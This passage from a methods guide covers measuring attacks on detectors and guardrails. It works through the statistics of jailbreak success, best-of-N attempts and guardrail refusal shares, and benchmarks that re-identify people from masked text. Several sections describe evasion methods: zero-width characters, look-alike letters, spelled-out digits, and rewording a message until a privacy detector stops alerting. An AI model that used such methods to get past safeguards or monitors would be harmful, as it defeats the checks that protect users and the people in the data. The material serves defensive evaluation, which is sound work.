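It also matters whether a rate counts texts or attempts, because an attacker can succeed on a much larger share of texts than of attempts, as the example with five rewriters showed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to comply with requests it should refuse. One study reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 attempts per request and the older one had a single attempt, so the figures cannot show which method is better.

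Errors in judging success can also distort a comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and an automatic judge classifies about 80% of the outcomes correctly on both. But the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge wrongly accepts more failures on one system and wrongly rejects more successes on the other. This is another reason to measure a validity judge's errors separately for each attacker.

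### At least one success in *k* attempts

Suppose each attempt on a text succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one success})=1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.02 and *k* = 50, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the attacker succeeds about 64% of the time. A detector that stops 98% of single attempts can therefore fail against most attackers who try 50 times.

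The formula applies to a single text. Because texts differ in difficulty, putting their average success rate into the formula gives too high a result. Suppose that each attempt has a 20% chance of evading the classifier for ten out of 100 texts, and no chance for the other 90. The average is again 2%, but after 50 attempts the attacker has succeeded on about ten texts, not the 64 that the formula gives. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows the same pattern in real data. Success on any single problem follows the formula, but the average over problems of unequal difficulty approaches 100% much more slowly.

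Applying the formula to each text separately can produce the opposite error. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 jailbreak attempts on each of 159 harmful requests to predict success after 1,000 attempts. Using each request's observed success rate in the formula gave predictions that were off by 12.04 percentage points on average, and never too high. If all 100 attempts on a request fail, its observed rate is zero, so the formula predicts that every further attempt will fail too. But if the true rate is 0.5%, at least one of 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed. Feng and colleagues reduced the average error to 1.66 points by fitting a beta distribution to the success rates across requests.

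### Measuring success at several budgets

Each attempt by an adaptive attacker uses what the attacker learned from earlier ones, so the attempts are not independent. *LBA* gives the success rates of TextFooler and a similar program, TextBugger, against the BERT classifier.

| Queries per review | TextBugger | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32.6% | 13.7% |
| 100 | 58.9% | 51.9% |
| 150 | 63.3% | 73.2% |

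After 150 queries, TextFooler succeeds on twice as many reviews as the roughly 36% expected if each block of 50 queries were an independent attempt with a 13.7% chance of success. This is probably because it uses its first queries to find out which words matter. Which program does better also depends on the number of queries allowed. TextBugger is ahead at 50 queries but falls behind with more. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal between two jailbreak methods at 15 attempts. Experiments at NIST on attacks that hijack AI agents also suggest that multiple attempts may give more realistic results.

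Some attacks use extra queries to improve a rewrite that already works. In the same comparison, the decision-only attacks succeeded on 90.7% of reviews with 50 queries and 94.6% with 150. Over that range, the share of words that HQA-Attack changed fell from 25% to 14%. A plot of raw success would be almost flat and would not show this improvement, so testers should also plot valid success.

Testers cannot always get these figures from one long run. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reserves part of its query budget for finding the words that keep a label from changing, and that allows heavier changes while many queries remain. Its first 100 queries under a budget of 500 can therefore differ from a run limited to 100, so the tester has to run it separately for each budget.

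### No evasions in 200 texts

Suppose an attacker fails on all 200 texts in a test. If the true success rate were *p*, and the texts were independent, this would happen with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^{200}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/200}\approx 0.015$$

Dividing 3 by the number of texts gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 1.5%. This limit applies only to this attacker, this budget and texts like those in the test.

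Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs 299 trials without a failure to have less than a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a system that fails 1% of the time. Kaur also shows why the number of trials is not enough by itself. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of weak systems and 10% of robust ones, a failed campaign is nine times as likely with a robust system as with a weak one. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of robust systems, a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as likely with a robust system, so it is weak evidence of which kind the tester has.

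A reported 0% should also come with its counts, because one evasion in 300 texts (0.3%) rounds to 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published. One result came from repeated runs of a single task, so it describes variation within that task. Another counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and describes variation between tasks. Using the same formula for the upper limit would not make the two results comparable.

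### Twenty successes in 40 texts

A success rate of 50% from 40 texts is much less certain than it looks. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of texts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p̂* = 0.5 and *n* = 40, the interval runs from about 35% to 65%, so the attacker could be beating the detector on about a third of texts or on nearly two-thirds.

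The usual textbook interval leaves out the terms in *z*², which makes it unreliable near 0% and 100%. With no successes in 200 texts, its width is zero. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of fewer than 50 texts from classifiers with high accuracy and found that, in some cases, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value 60% of the time or less. The Wilson interval did much better. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against using the textbook method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

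The sample size needed depends on the rate the tester expects. To estimate a detection rate to within 5 percentage points, Anglin's table gives 145 target texts if the detector catches 90% of them and 245 if it catches 80%. At 50%, the Wilson formula gives about 380. Doubling the precision takes roughly four times as many texts. These numbers count only the texts in the rate's denominator. If the tester wants the success rate among texts the detector initially caught, and it catches half of all target texts, the initial sample has to be twice as large.

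### Comparing two attackers on the same texts

When two attackers work on the same texts, the tester should compare them text by text. Suppose a static rewriter and an adaptive attacker each try 100 texts:

| | Adaptive succeeds | Adaptive fails |
|---|---|---|
| Static succeeds | 20 | 5 |
| Static fails | 15 | 60 |

The static rewriter succeeds on 25 texts and the adaptive attacker on 35. The 80 texts with the same outcome for both do not favour either one. McNemar's test uses only the other 20, which split 15 to 5 in favour of the adaptive attacker. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. A test that treated the results as coming from two separate sets of texts would give a figure of about 12%, and the tester might dismiss the difference.

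*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, calculates this test exactly when fewer than 25 texts differ and uses an approximation otherwise. The tester should also report the size of the difference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Bonett–Price interval for paired yes-or-no results. In this example, the interval runs from about 1 to 19 percentage points, so the adaptive attacker is probably better, but perhaps by very little.

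### Many spans from one document

Some detectors label short passages, or spans, instead of whole texts. Spans from the same document share an author, a subject and a style, so a detector that misses one is more likely to miss the next. Anglin measures the effect with

$$\text{design effect}=1+\rho(B-1)$$

where *B* is the number of spans per document and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes within a document. With 200 spans from 20 documents and *ρ* = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 9, or 2.8. The 200 spans carry about as much information as 71 independent ones.

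If the attacker fails on all 200 spans, the upper limit is then about 4%, not 1.5%. If all spans in a document always had the same outcome, there would be only 20 independent observations and the limit would be 13.9%. The tester cannot estimate *ρ* from a test with no successes, so *ρ* has to come from earlier data. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a test of an AI evaluator in which the limit also depended on the unit counted. Counting 0 false alarms in 20 independent components gave a limit of 13.9%, and a finer count of the same results, 0 in 54, gave 5.4%. The paper based its safety claim on the 20 components.

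The same caution applies to several paraphrases of one text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that account for such groups, including in paired comparisons. If there are enough documents, it is simpler to draw one span from each.

### Separating the classifier from the system around it

A classifier often works alongside other safeguards, so a low attack success rate for the whole system may have little to do with the classifier. A guardrail is a classifier that screens requests before they reach a language model, but the model can also refuse requests itself. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many refusals came from the guardrail.

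When the guardrail blocked a request, it returned a fixed message and the request never reached the model. Zhang and colleagues counted the guardrail's refusals by searching for exact copies of that message, and used a language-model judge to count the model's refusals. They divided the guardrail's refusals by all refusals to get its share. They tested two models with 100 harmful requests in each condition.

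| What the guardrail read | Guardrail refusals | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Only the first two conditions can occur in real use, since an attacker would not supply the plain request.

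Zhang and colleagues also ran the models without the guardrail, because a share of refusals does not measure how much harm the guardrail prevents. In one test with disguised requests, the guardrail blocked 28 requests but lowered attack success only from 57% to 48%. Many of the blocked requests would probably have failed anyway. Testers of any combined system can do the same by recording which part stopped each text, then running the same texts without the classifier.

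### An example of a results table

The figures below are invented. The tester set the detector's threshold at 0.82 on 5,000 separate human texts and kept it there. The test used 1,000 other human texts and 400 AI-written ones, each from a different document. The static test paraphrased every text once. The adaptive attacker saw the detector's scores, attacked the 320 AI-written texts that the detector had caught, and submitted the other 80 unchanged. Annotators checked every evasion for validity. Each rewrite cost $0.02, including the query. Brackets contain 95% Wilson intervals.

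| Measure | Clean | Static | Adaptive, up to 10 queries | Adaptive, up to 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written texts caught before rewriting | 320 of 400: 80% (76–84%) | Same texts | Same texts | Same texts |
| Human texts flagged | 10 of 1,000: 1.0% (0.5–1.8%) | 24 of 1,000, paraphrased: 2.4% (1.6–3.5%) | As clean | As clean |
| Raw evasions among the 320 caught | – | 80: 25% | 144: 45% | 208: 65% |
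| Valid evasions among the 320 caught | – | 64: 20% (16–25%) | 112: 35% (30–40%) | 160: 50% (45–55%) |
| Valid AI-written texts missed, out of all 400 | 80: 20% | 124: 31% | 192: 48% | 240: 60% |
| Average queries per attacked text | – | None used for feedback | 7.3 | 24.3 |
| Cost of rewriting the AI-written texts | – | $8 | $47 | $156 |

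## Testing quasi-identifier detectors with indirect phrasing

Unlike a detector of AI-written text, which gives a whole document one score, a quasi-identifier detector has to find particular details in a document and work out what a reader could learn by combining them. Organisations use such detectors to clean records before publishing them, and individuals can use them to check a message before sending it. Most people who write these texts, like the person who mentioned a neighbour's insulin, aren't trying to evade a detector, so a static test with realistic phrasing suits these detectors.

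### Why combinations matter

*The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) defines a direct identifier as a value unique to one person, such as a full name, telephone number or bank account. A quasi-identifier is a detail outsiders may already know, such as gender, employer or date of birth, that identifies a person only in combination with other details. The best-known combination is postal code, gender and date of birth. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) cites estimates that these three details singled out 87% of people in the United States in 1990 and 63% in 2000.

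The following figures are invented. They describe a town of 20,000 people and assume that gender, year of birth and profession are unrelated.

| What a text reveals | People in the town who match |
|---|---|
| A woman | 10,000 |
| Someone born in 1980 | 250 |
| A vet | 8 |
| A woman born in 1980 | about 125 |
| A woman who is a vet | about 4 |
| A woman born in 1980 who is a vet | 0.05 expected |

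With an expected number of 0.05, a woman who matches all three details is almost certainly the only one.

A dataset is *k*-anonymous if every person in it shares their combination of quasi-identifiers with at least *k* − 1 others. The UK's standard for publishing health data uses *k* = 5, according to *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026). In the invented town, each detail alone matches at least eight people and would pass, but the combination "a woman who is a vet" would fail.

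*k*-anonymity suits tables, where the publisher can see every column. Text has no columns, and Pilán and colleagues point out that it can contain unlimited kinds of quasi-identifier. *k*-anonymity also limits only how precisely a reader can match a record to a person. If five people share the same quasi-identifiers and all have diabetes, a reader who knows one of them learns about the illness without knowing which record is theirs. Tests therefore measure both re-identification, where the reader works out who the person is, and attribute inference, where the reader learns something private about someone whose identity they may already know.

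### Marking spans in court cases

Pilán and colleagues built their benchmark from 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Twelve law students annotated the judgments and were given the name of one person to protect in each. They marked every phrase that contained personal information, starting from a program's suggestions, and classified each one as a direct identifier, a quasi-identifier or something that could stay. About 4% of the marked phrases were direct identifiers, 63% were quasi-identifiers and the rest could stay. Earlier collections mostly labelled fixed categories such as names and dates, whether or not they helped identify anyone.

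The main measure is recall, the share of identifiers that a tool masks. An identifier counts as masked only if the tool hides every mention of it, because a single visible mention still reveals it. Pilán and colleagues also report recall separately for direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers. Microsoft's tool Presidio had 71% recall overall on the test cases, but only 46% for direct identifiers. It missed all the case numbers, each of which identifies an applicant. A language model trained on the annotated cases reached 100% for direct identifiers and 92% for quasi-identifiers.

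Even the separate figure for quasi-identifiers weights them all equally. Suppose a text from the invented town contains all three details, and two tools each mask one of them. The first leaves "woman" and "born in 1980", which fit about 125 people. The second leaves "woman" and "vet", which fit about four. Both tools have a recall of one in three. Krčo and colleagues also object that a tool can score well by removing common details while missing rare ones.

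Recall can also understate a tool's performance, because several different sets of masks may protect the same person and the tool scores lower if it chooses a different set from the annotators. The student annotators agreed on only 67% of spans. Pilán and colleagues therefore keep every annotator's choices and average over them.

Readers can also draw conclusions from the text that remains after masking. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured what an adversary could still infer about each person in 675 legal and online documents. Even with more than 90% of the marked spans masked, protection against inference fell as low as 33%. Anonymisation aimed at one person also left the others in the document much more exposed. The court-case benchmark would not show this, since it protects only one person per case.

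### From census records to re-identification

Krčo and colleagues replaced recall with an estimate of how many people an attacker could identify after anonymisation. Their procedure had six steps:

1. Draw a person from a public sample of US census records, and choose five of nine quasi-identifiers, including state, date of birth, race and occupation. Keep the person only if those five details would almost certainly single them out.
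2. Add an invented direct identifier, such as a telephone number.
3. Have GPT-4.1 write a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting that mentions the details in a chosen form.
4. Run an anonymisation tool on the text.
5. Have GPT-4.1 read the result and guess the details.
6. Count the person as re-identified if a guess at a direct identifier is right. Otherwise, use the correctly guessed quasi-identifiers to estimate the chance of picking out the right person from the US population, and count any chance above 20%.

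The 20% limit corresponds to *k* = 5, since a random choice among five matching people is right one time in five.

The three forms differ in how openly the text states a detail:

| Form | State of residence | Marital status |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "I live in the state of California, CA." | "I am divorced." |
| Non-standard | "I've been in cali for as long as I remember." | "I'm not married any more." |
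| Implicit | "I usually catch the BART when going to work." | "Things shifted after Amy and I split up." |

BART is a rail network in the San Francisco area. Only the implicit form is indirect phrasing, and it applies only to quasi-identifiers, because people cannot realistically hint at a telephone number in conversation.

The main comparison covered 100 profiles and 12 tools. Six look for fixed categories of words, one replaces words at random with similar ones, and five are language models instructed to find or remove personal details. The table gives the share of people re-identified for four of the tools.

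| | Standard | Non-standard | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anonymisation | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Average of the 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| UniNER | 41% | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |

The tools prevented the smallest share of re-identifications when the details were implicit, even though the average re-identification rate with the tools was also lowest there, at 28%. Without any tool, the attacker re-identified only 32% of people from implicit details (top row), so the tools prevented about one re-identification in eight. They prevented more than half when the details were in standard form and about 30% when the form was non-standard. The 28% is low mainly because GPT-4.1 could not work out enough from the original texts, which also contained no direct identifiers.

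UniNER's 37% is higher than the figure for no anonymisation. Removing words should not help an attacker, so the difference is probably chance variation in the guesses. With 100 profiles, the 95% interval around 32% runs from about 24% to 42%, so gaps of a few points between tools mean little.

The baseline also depends on the attacker. A stronger model might infer more from the same hints, which would raise the 32% and could also raise the 28%. Krčo and colleagues tried GPT-5, but it often refused to guess. However, the test favors the attacker by ignoring wrong guesses. A real attacker does not know which guesses are right, and one wrong detail can lead to the wrong person.

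Telling GPT-4.1 what to remove helped mainly with details that the text stated directly. On 50 of the profiles, Krčo and colleagues added all 15 kinds of identifier to the model's redaction prompt. Re-identification fell from 30% to 14% for standard mentions but only from 18% to 16% for implicit ones. Another tool, which repeatedly rewrites a text in response to an attacker's guesses, worked better with a full list than with a generic one, even when the details were implicit. Replacing each conversation with a summary of at most two sentences cut re-identification for implicit mentions to 1%, but it removed nearly all the content. Azure's rates were low for a similar reason, as it often removed harmless text. Re-identification rates should therefore be reported with a measure of how much useful text survived.

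### Details that the recipient needs

It makes sense to count every surviving clue against the tool when a record will be published, but a person who asks for advice may have to reveal some private facts to get a useful answer. Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues (2026), in *CAPID*, give the example of a warehouse supervisor with chronic back pain who lives in Springfield, has two children and wants to feel less tired after long shifts. Only the job and the back pain help to answer the question. Their detector marks each personal detail and labels it by type and relevance, so that a program can mask only the irrelevant ones.

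The researchers trained small language models on 2,107 synthetic examples, which five annotators had checked and corrected. Among the details it located correctly, the 8-billion-parameter version judged relevance correctly 93% of the time on synthetic test texts and 80% of the time on 150 excerpts from Reddit. The figures for GPT-4.1-mini were 84% and 69%. The lower scores on Reddit suggest that synthetic tests can overstate how well a detector works on real text. The true gap may be larger, because the researchers wrote the questions for 100 of the 150 excerpts themselves to make relevance clear.

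Ponomarenko and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer the Reddit questions from two versions of each text, one with every detected detail masked and one with the relevant details left in. A GPT-4 judge preferred the answer from the second version in 80% of cases. This comparison measures how useful the answers are, but it doesn't measure privacy. The detector judges each detail by its relevance to the question, and several relevant details can together identify someone. If the vet in the invented town asked about pregnancy and working with X-rays, her gender and profession would both be relevant, and together they would narrow the search to about four people.

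### Cues that are weak alone

*QuasiLeak-Bench* addresses both the recipient's needs and the effect of combinations. It contains 5,000 messages, each with a profile of the sender and a policy for eight attributes: age, gender, nationality, education, occupation, income, relationship and health. The policy specifies whether the sender wants to share each attribute, wants to hide it or doesn't mind. A sender might share an illness with a clinic but hide it from a landlord.

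The harm in this test is attribute inference. The paper uses "quasi-identifier" for any detail that helps reveal a private attribute, even if the recipient already knows the sender's name. These details are called cues below.

In the paper's main example, someone with diabetes writes to an accommodation provider without naming the condition. The message mentions a juice box by the bed, a fridge that stays cold and a list of carbohydrate grams. Many guests might want any one of these, but together they suggest a person who has to keep insulin cool, count carbohydrates and treat low blood sugar at night.

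To build such messages in large numbers, the researchers fixed the cues first and wrote the text around them:

1. GPT-5.5 proposed cues for an attribute without stating it.
2. Claude Opus 4.8, the verifier, read each cue alone and reported its confidence in the true value. The pipeline discarded cues that revealed too much or nothing.
3. The pipeline combined the remaining cues into groups of two to four and kept the groups that the verifier found revealing.
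4. GPT-5.5 wrote a message that contained every cue word for word, along with two to four distractors, details that look private but reveal nothing true about the sender.
5. A panel of models checked the message for other leaks and for realism, and people decided the unclear cases.

The verifier's thresholds apply to a rescaled confidence called lift. If *S* is the verifier's confidence in the true value and *b* is the confidence that a blind guess would deserve, then

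$$L=\frac{S-b}{1-b}$$

A lift of 0 is no better than guessing and a lift of 1 is certainty. Each cue alone must have a lift above 0 and below 0.45, and the whole group must reach at least 0.50. The gap between the two thresholds keeps out borderline cases. For health, *b* is 0.14. The confidence values in this table are invented to show how the diabetes example could pass:

| What the verifier reads | Confidence in diabetes | Lift |
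|---|---|---|
| The juice box | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| The cold fridge | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| The carbohydrate list | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Whether a cue counts as weak depends on the confidence of a blind guess. For gender, that is 50%, so a cue that raises the verifier's confidence to 72% still counts as weak, and a group needs only 75%. Most cues are well below the limit, with a median lift of 0.24.

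The verifier also sees the correct answer when it gives its confidence, which could bias it toward judging a group revealing. As a check, three models from other families tried to name the attribute's value without seeing the answer. Each was right for 67% to 71% of 500 groups, compared with about 20% by chance. In a separate audit of 795 groups by two human reviewers, both agreed that the group was revealing in 77% of cases, and at least one agreed in 95%. So most of the groups do reveal the labeled attribute, but some of a detector's apparent misses are debatable.

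### Scoring a group of cues

A detector has to return the cues in each group, name the attribute they reveal and report only what the sender wants to hide. The main score, policy group F1, combines these requirements. Suppose a detector returns *r* phrases for a group of *g* cues, and *m* of them match. If it names the right attribute and the policy hides that attribute, the credit is

$$c=\left(\frac{m}{g}\right)^2\times\frac{m}{r}$$

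The first factor penalises missing cues and the second penalises extra phrases. In the diabetes example, a detector that returns all three cues scores 1. It scores (2/3)², or 4/9, if it returns only the fridge and the juice box, and 3/4 if it returns all three cues and an unrelated phrase. A detector that attributes the cues to occupation normally scores 0.

The final score adds up the credit over all messages:

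$$\text{F1}=\frac{2C}{P+K+H}$$

Here *C* is the total credit, *P* is the number of groups the detector reported, *K* is the number of those that flag information the sender wants to share, and *H* is the number of groups it should have found. Suppose a message contains two groups to hide, one about diabetes and one about income. A detector finds two of the three diabetes cues, misses the income group and flags the sender's nationality, which the policy allows the message to reveal. Then *C* is 4/9, *P* is 2, *K* is 1 and *H* is 2, so F1 is about 0.18, or 18 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100.

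This measure is strict, because finding two of the three diabetes cues may be enough for a useful warning. The researchers therefore rescored every detector, giving it full marks for cues whenever the ones it missed were not enough to reveal the attribute. The best model's score rose from 75.4 to 80.3 and the best small local model's from 24.2 to 30.5, so the strict scoring does not explain the large gap between them.

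### Models, existing tools and people

The models in this comparison received instructions and three solved examples. A local model runs on the sender's own computer, so it can check a message for privacy without disclosing it to an outside company. The paper takes 14 billion parameters (14B) as the largest model size an ordinary computer can run.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Policy group F1 |
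|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7 | 77.2 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.3 | 61.9 | 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.0 | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B, a larger local model | 51.3 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B, the best local model up to 14B | 20.6 | 29.3 | 24.2 |
| CAPID's 8B model | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Presidio | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| People without help, on 200 messages | 34.8 | 17.1 | 23.0 |

Most small models failed at the first step: 14 of the 17 local set-ups up to 14B completely missed more than three-quarters of the groups. Recall also varied by attribute. The large commercial models averaged 76.5 for education but only 33.9 for income, so an overall score is a poor guide to how well a model detects a particular attribute.

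All seven existing privacy detectors scored below 10, even when a language model sorted the output of three of them into groups. The phrases they returned contained at most 27.4% of the cues to be hidden, and no later step could recover the rest. Presidio scored zero, but it looks for names, numbers and similar items, and this score does not mean that it does that job badly. Still, a sender who relies on it gets no protection against this kind of inference.

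The human score comes from four of the paper's authors, who each read 50 messages alongside the profile and policy. They knew what kind of clue to look for, so ordinary senders would probably do worse. Their score rose to 53.7 when they could see Claude Opus 5's suggestions, but the model alone scored 60.1 on the same messages. The reviewers found only two of the 32 groups the model had missed. This casts doubt on any test whose labels depend on people noticing such cues unaided. *QuasiLeak-Bench* avoids the problem by planting the cues, so their locations are known.

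### Training a small model on the benchmark

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 3,500 of the messages. On 1,000 test messages from senders not in the training data, its score rose from 7.7 to an average of 79.8 over three training runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.6 on the same messages. A model small enough to run on a laptop can therefore learn the task, at least as it is defined in this benchmark.

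The same pipeline produced the training and test messages, which raises the problem of a detector that learns a rewriter's style. The paper reports several tests of what the small model had learned:

- **New wording.** Recall was 78.1 on 451 groups whose cues never appeared word for word in training, and 86.0 on 26 groups whose cues all did.
- **New situations.** Leaving four kinds of message out of training, such as one type of booking or application, made little difference to the results on them.
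- **Surface patterns.** A simple program that saw only features such as sentence length, position and punctuation could locate cues better than chance. It picked out 40% of each message's sentences, and these contained every cue for 39.6% of groups, compared with 12.2% for a random choice. But the trained model did almost as well on the groups this program missed (78.5) as on the ones it found (80.6).
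- **Human writing.** In 20 speeches and court exchanges, the trained model found at least part of the marked group in 9 to 12 texts, depending on the training run. The untrained model found none, and four large commercial models found part of it in 17 to 19.

The first three tests make memorised phrases and crude patterns unlikely explanations, but their messages all come from one pipeline, with GPT-5.5 as the writer and Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge of what is revealing. Only the last test uses text from outside that pipeline. The small model beats the best commercial model on synthetic messages but trails the commercial models on this human text. The last test has only twenty texts, which are too few to measure the gap well. All of them concern occupation, such as one in which a US legislator thanks a senator and mentions the Senate's opening prayer, so the test doesn't measure how well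 the models detect clues about health or income.

More human examples are hard to find. The researchers searched 700 documents whose authors' details were on record, and only these 20 had a group that passed the quality check outright. The synthetic messages average 628 words, which is long for a restaurant booking or a refund request, and at least one of two model judges marked the prose as unnatural in about half of the messages they both rated. The more cues and distractors a message contained per word, the more often the judges marked it as unnatural. Real messages may therefore contain fewer cues, or cues that are harder to spot.

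### Rewording until the warning disappears

Both benchmarks fixed the phrasing before any detector read it. Their scores are averages over those phrasings and don't measure worst-case robustness. To measure how many private facts a detector catches regardless of phrasing, a tester would have to express each fact in several ways and record the results for each fact. Neither benchmark reports this.

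*QuasiLeak-Bench* also limits the reader to one message. A landlord who has exchanged ten emails with a tenant can combine cues from all of them, but a detector that checks each email separately may flag none of them.

The largest gap concerns what senders do after a warning. Suppose the guest with diabetes sees an alert, changes "carb grams listed" to "nutrition labels on the food", and keeps rewording and rechecking the message until the alert disappears. The guest only wants privacy, but is following the same procedure as an adaptive attacker. The result is wording that the detector misses, whether or not the accommodation provider can still guess the illness. Researchers could test this by letting people revise their messages until the detector raises no alert, then asking other readers what they can infer from the final versions.

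## Testing quasi-identifier detectors against adaptive opponents

A detector of private details faces two opponents. One is a writer who rewords the information until the detector no longer flags it. The other is a reader who sees only the text the detector left in place and tries to infer the rest. Both can adapt, since the writer can learn from each alert and the reader can use one clue to find the next.

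### A writer and a reader

Suppose a company scans outgoing messages to stop staff from sending customers' health details. The opponent is a writer, an employee who wants to send the details anyway and succeeds if the message triggers no alert and the recipient still learns who has which illness. Now suppose a hospital uses the same detector to mask patient notes before publishing them. Here the opponent is a reader, someone who works out a patient's illness from masked notes that nobody wrote to evade the detector.

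The writer needs a phrasing that the detector doesn't recognise, while the reader needs enough clues in the unmasked text. A good result against one opponent is therefore little evidence of how a detector will do against the other. A detector that knows every spelling of "diabetes" would stop a writer who only varies the spelling, but a reader could still infer the condition from a published note that mentions carbohydrate counting and a cold fridge. A detector could also mask so much of an ordinary note that no reader learns anything, yet miss the same facts once a writer inserts invisible characters.

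### Eight ways to disguise an identifier

Ma and colleagues tested both opponents on BodhiPromptShield, their system for replacing private details before a text reaches an AI agent. To simulate the writer, they applied eight kinds of change to 200 documents with labelled personal details. The table gives the share of previously caught details that each detector missed after the changes. The heuristic detector follows handwritten rules, and the learned detector is a small statistical classifier that uses a word's spelling, shape and context.

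| Change | Heuristic detector | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 99.7% | 0.8% |
| Digits spelled out as words | 65.9% | 28.2% |
| Look-alike letters | 65.4% | 0.2% |
| Full-width characters | 50.6% | 0.9% |
| Spaces inside words | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| Numbers in place of letters | 33.6% | 0.0% |
| Capitals and small letters swapped | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Separators inside identification numbers | 0.0% | 0.0% |

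The test is static, although the paper calls this opponent adaptive. None of the eight changes, as the paper describes them, depends on the detector's response to an earlier version. A writer who could see the learned detector's responses and choose among the changes would evade it on at least 28.2% of the details that contain digits.

Swapped capitals and spelled-out digits work against the learned detector because they remove the shapes it relies on, such as a capital at the start of a name or a run of digits. Many of the heuristic detector's failures look easier to fix, because neither detector cleans its input first and a program like Shill and Nandi's would probably undo most of the invisible and look-alike characters.

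The learned detector looks weaker on a second measurement. Ma and colleagues repeated the attacks and measured the share of exact identifiers that remained readable in the text passed on to the agent. This share was 8.1% without an attack and between 45.5% and 72.9% after changes to word structure or spelling, although at least one of those changes had an evasion rate below 1% in the table. The two measurements may differ because a detector gets credit for catching an identifier even when it marks only part of it and leaves the rest readable. Testers should therefore check the released text as well as the detector's list of catches.

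The heuristic detector was much easier for writers to evade than the learned one, but it did no worse against human readers. In the annotation study described earlier, the annotator could still infer 4 of 17 facts after the heuristic detector had masked a set of texts, and 6 of 17 after the learned one had. These samples are too small to rank the detectors. In doing this masking, the heuristic detector also removed about 40% of the harmless text in that collection.

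All eight changes disguise explicit details, such as names, email addresses and account numbers, for example by writing out a telephone number in words. None of them replaces a stated fact with indirect hints, so the results do not show how either detector would handle a writer who mentions a juice box and a cold fridge instead of "diabetes".

### Guessing the values that a detector removed

Ma and colleagues tested the reader on records of tasks carried out by AI agents, each with a list of sensitive facts. They blanked out the most sensitive value in a fact, then asked a language model with 32 billion parameters to read the masked record and choose the missing value from four options. The wrong options were values of the same kind from other records, such as other names when a name was missing. Random guessing would get 25% of the 1,237 questions right.

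| Protection | Correct on all questions | Value still in the text | Correct when the value was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| Presidio, with placeholders | 79.0% | 46.4% | 66.6% |
| Rules and name recognition, with false values | 75.1% | 44.5% | 59.7% |
| Learned detector, with placeholders | 65.3% | 15.2% | 64.0% |

The learned detector left the value in the text about a third as often as Presidio did. But once the value was gone, the model chose correctly almost equally often with both tools. Removing more values stops people from copying them but does much less to stop people from working them out. Each tool removed different values, so the last column compares different sets of questions, and small gaps in it mean little.

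The 64.0% is not an estimate of how often a real reader would succeed, because a reader rarely has four options that include the right one, or a sentence that contains the rest of the private fact. That sentence alone may also give away part of the answer. Asking the same questions without the record would show how far above 25% the true baseline is. Ma and colleagues' human annotators had no options and judged 24% to 53% of the facts inferable after masking. Most real readers probably fall between these two situations.

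The options also have to be chosen carefully. In an earlier version of the test, the model chose between four complete facts, three of them from other records. It chose correctly at least 93% of the time, whichever tool had masked the text, because it could recognise which record it was reading without recovering anything private.

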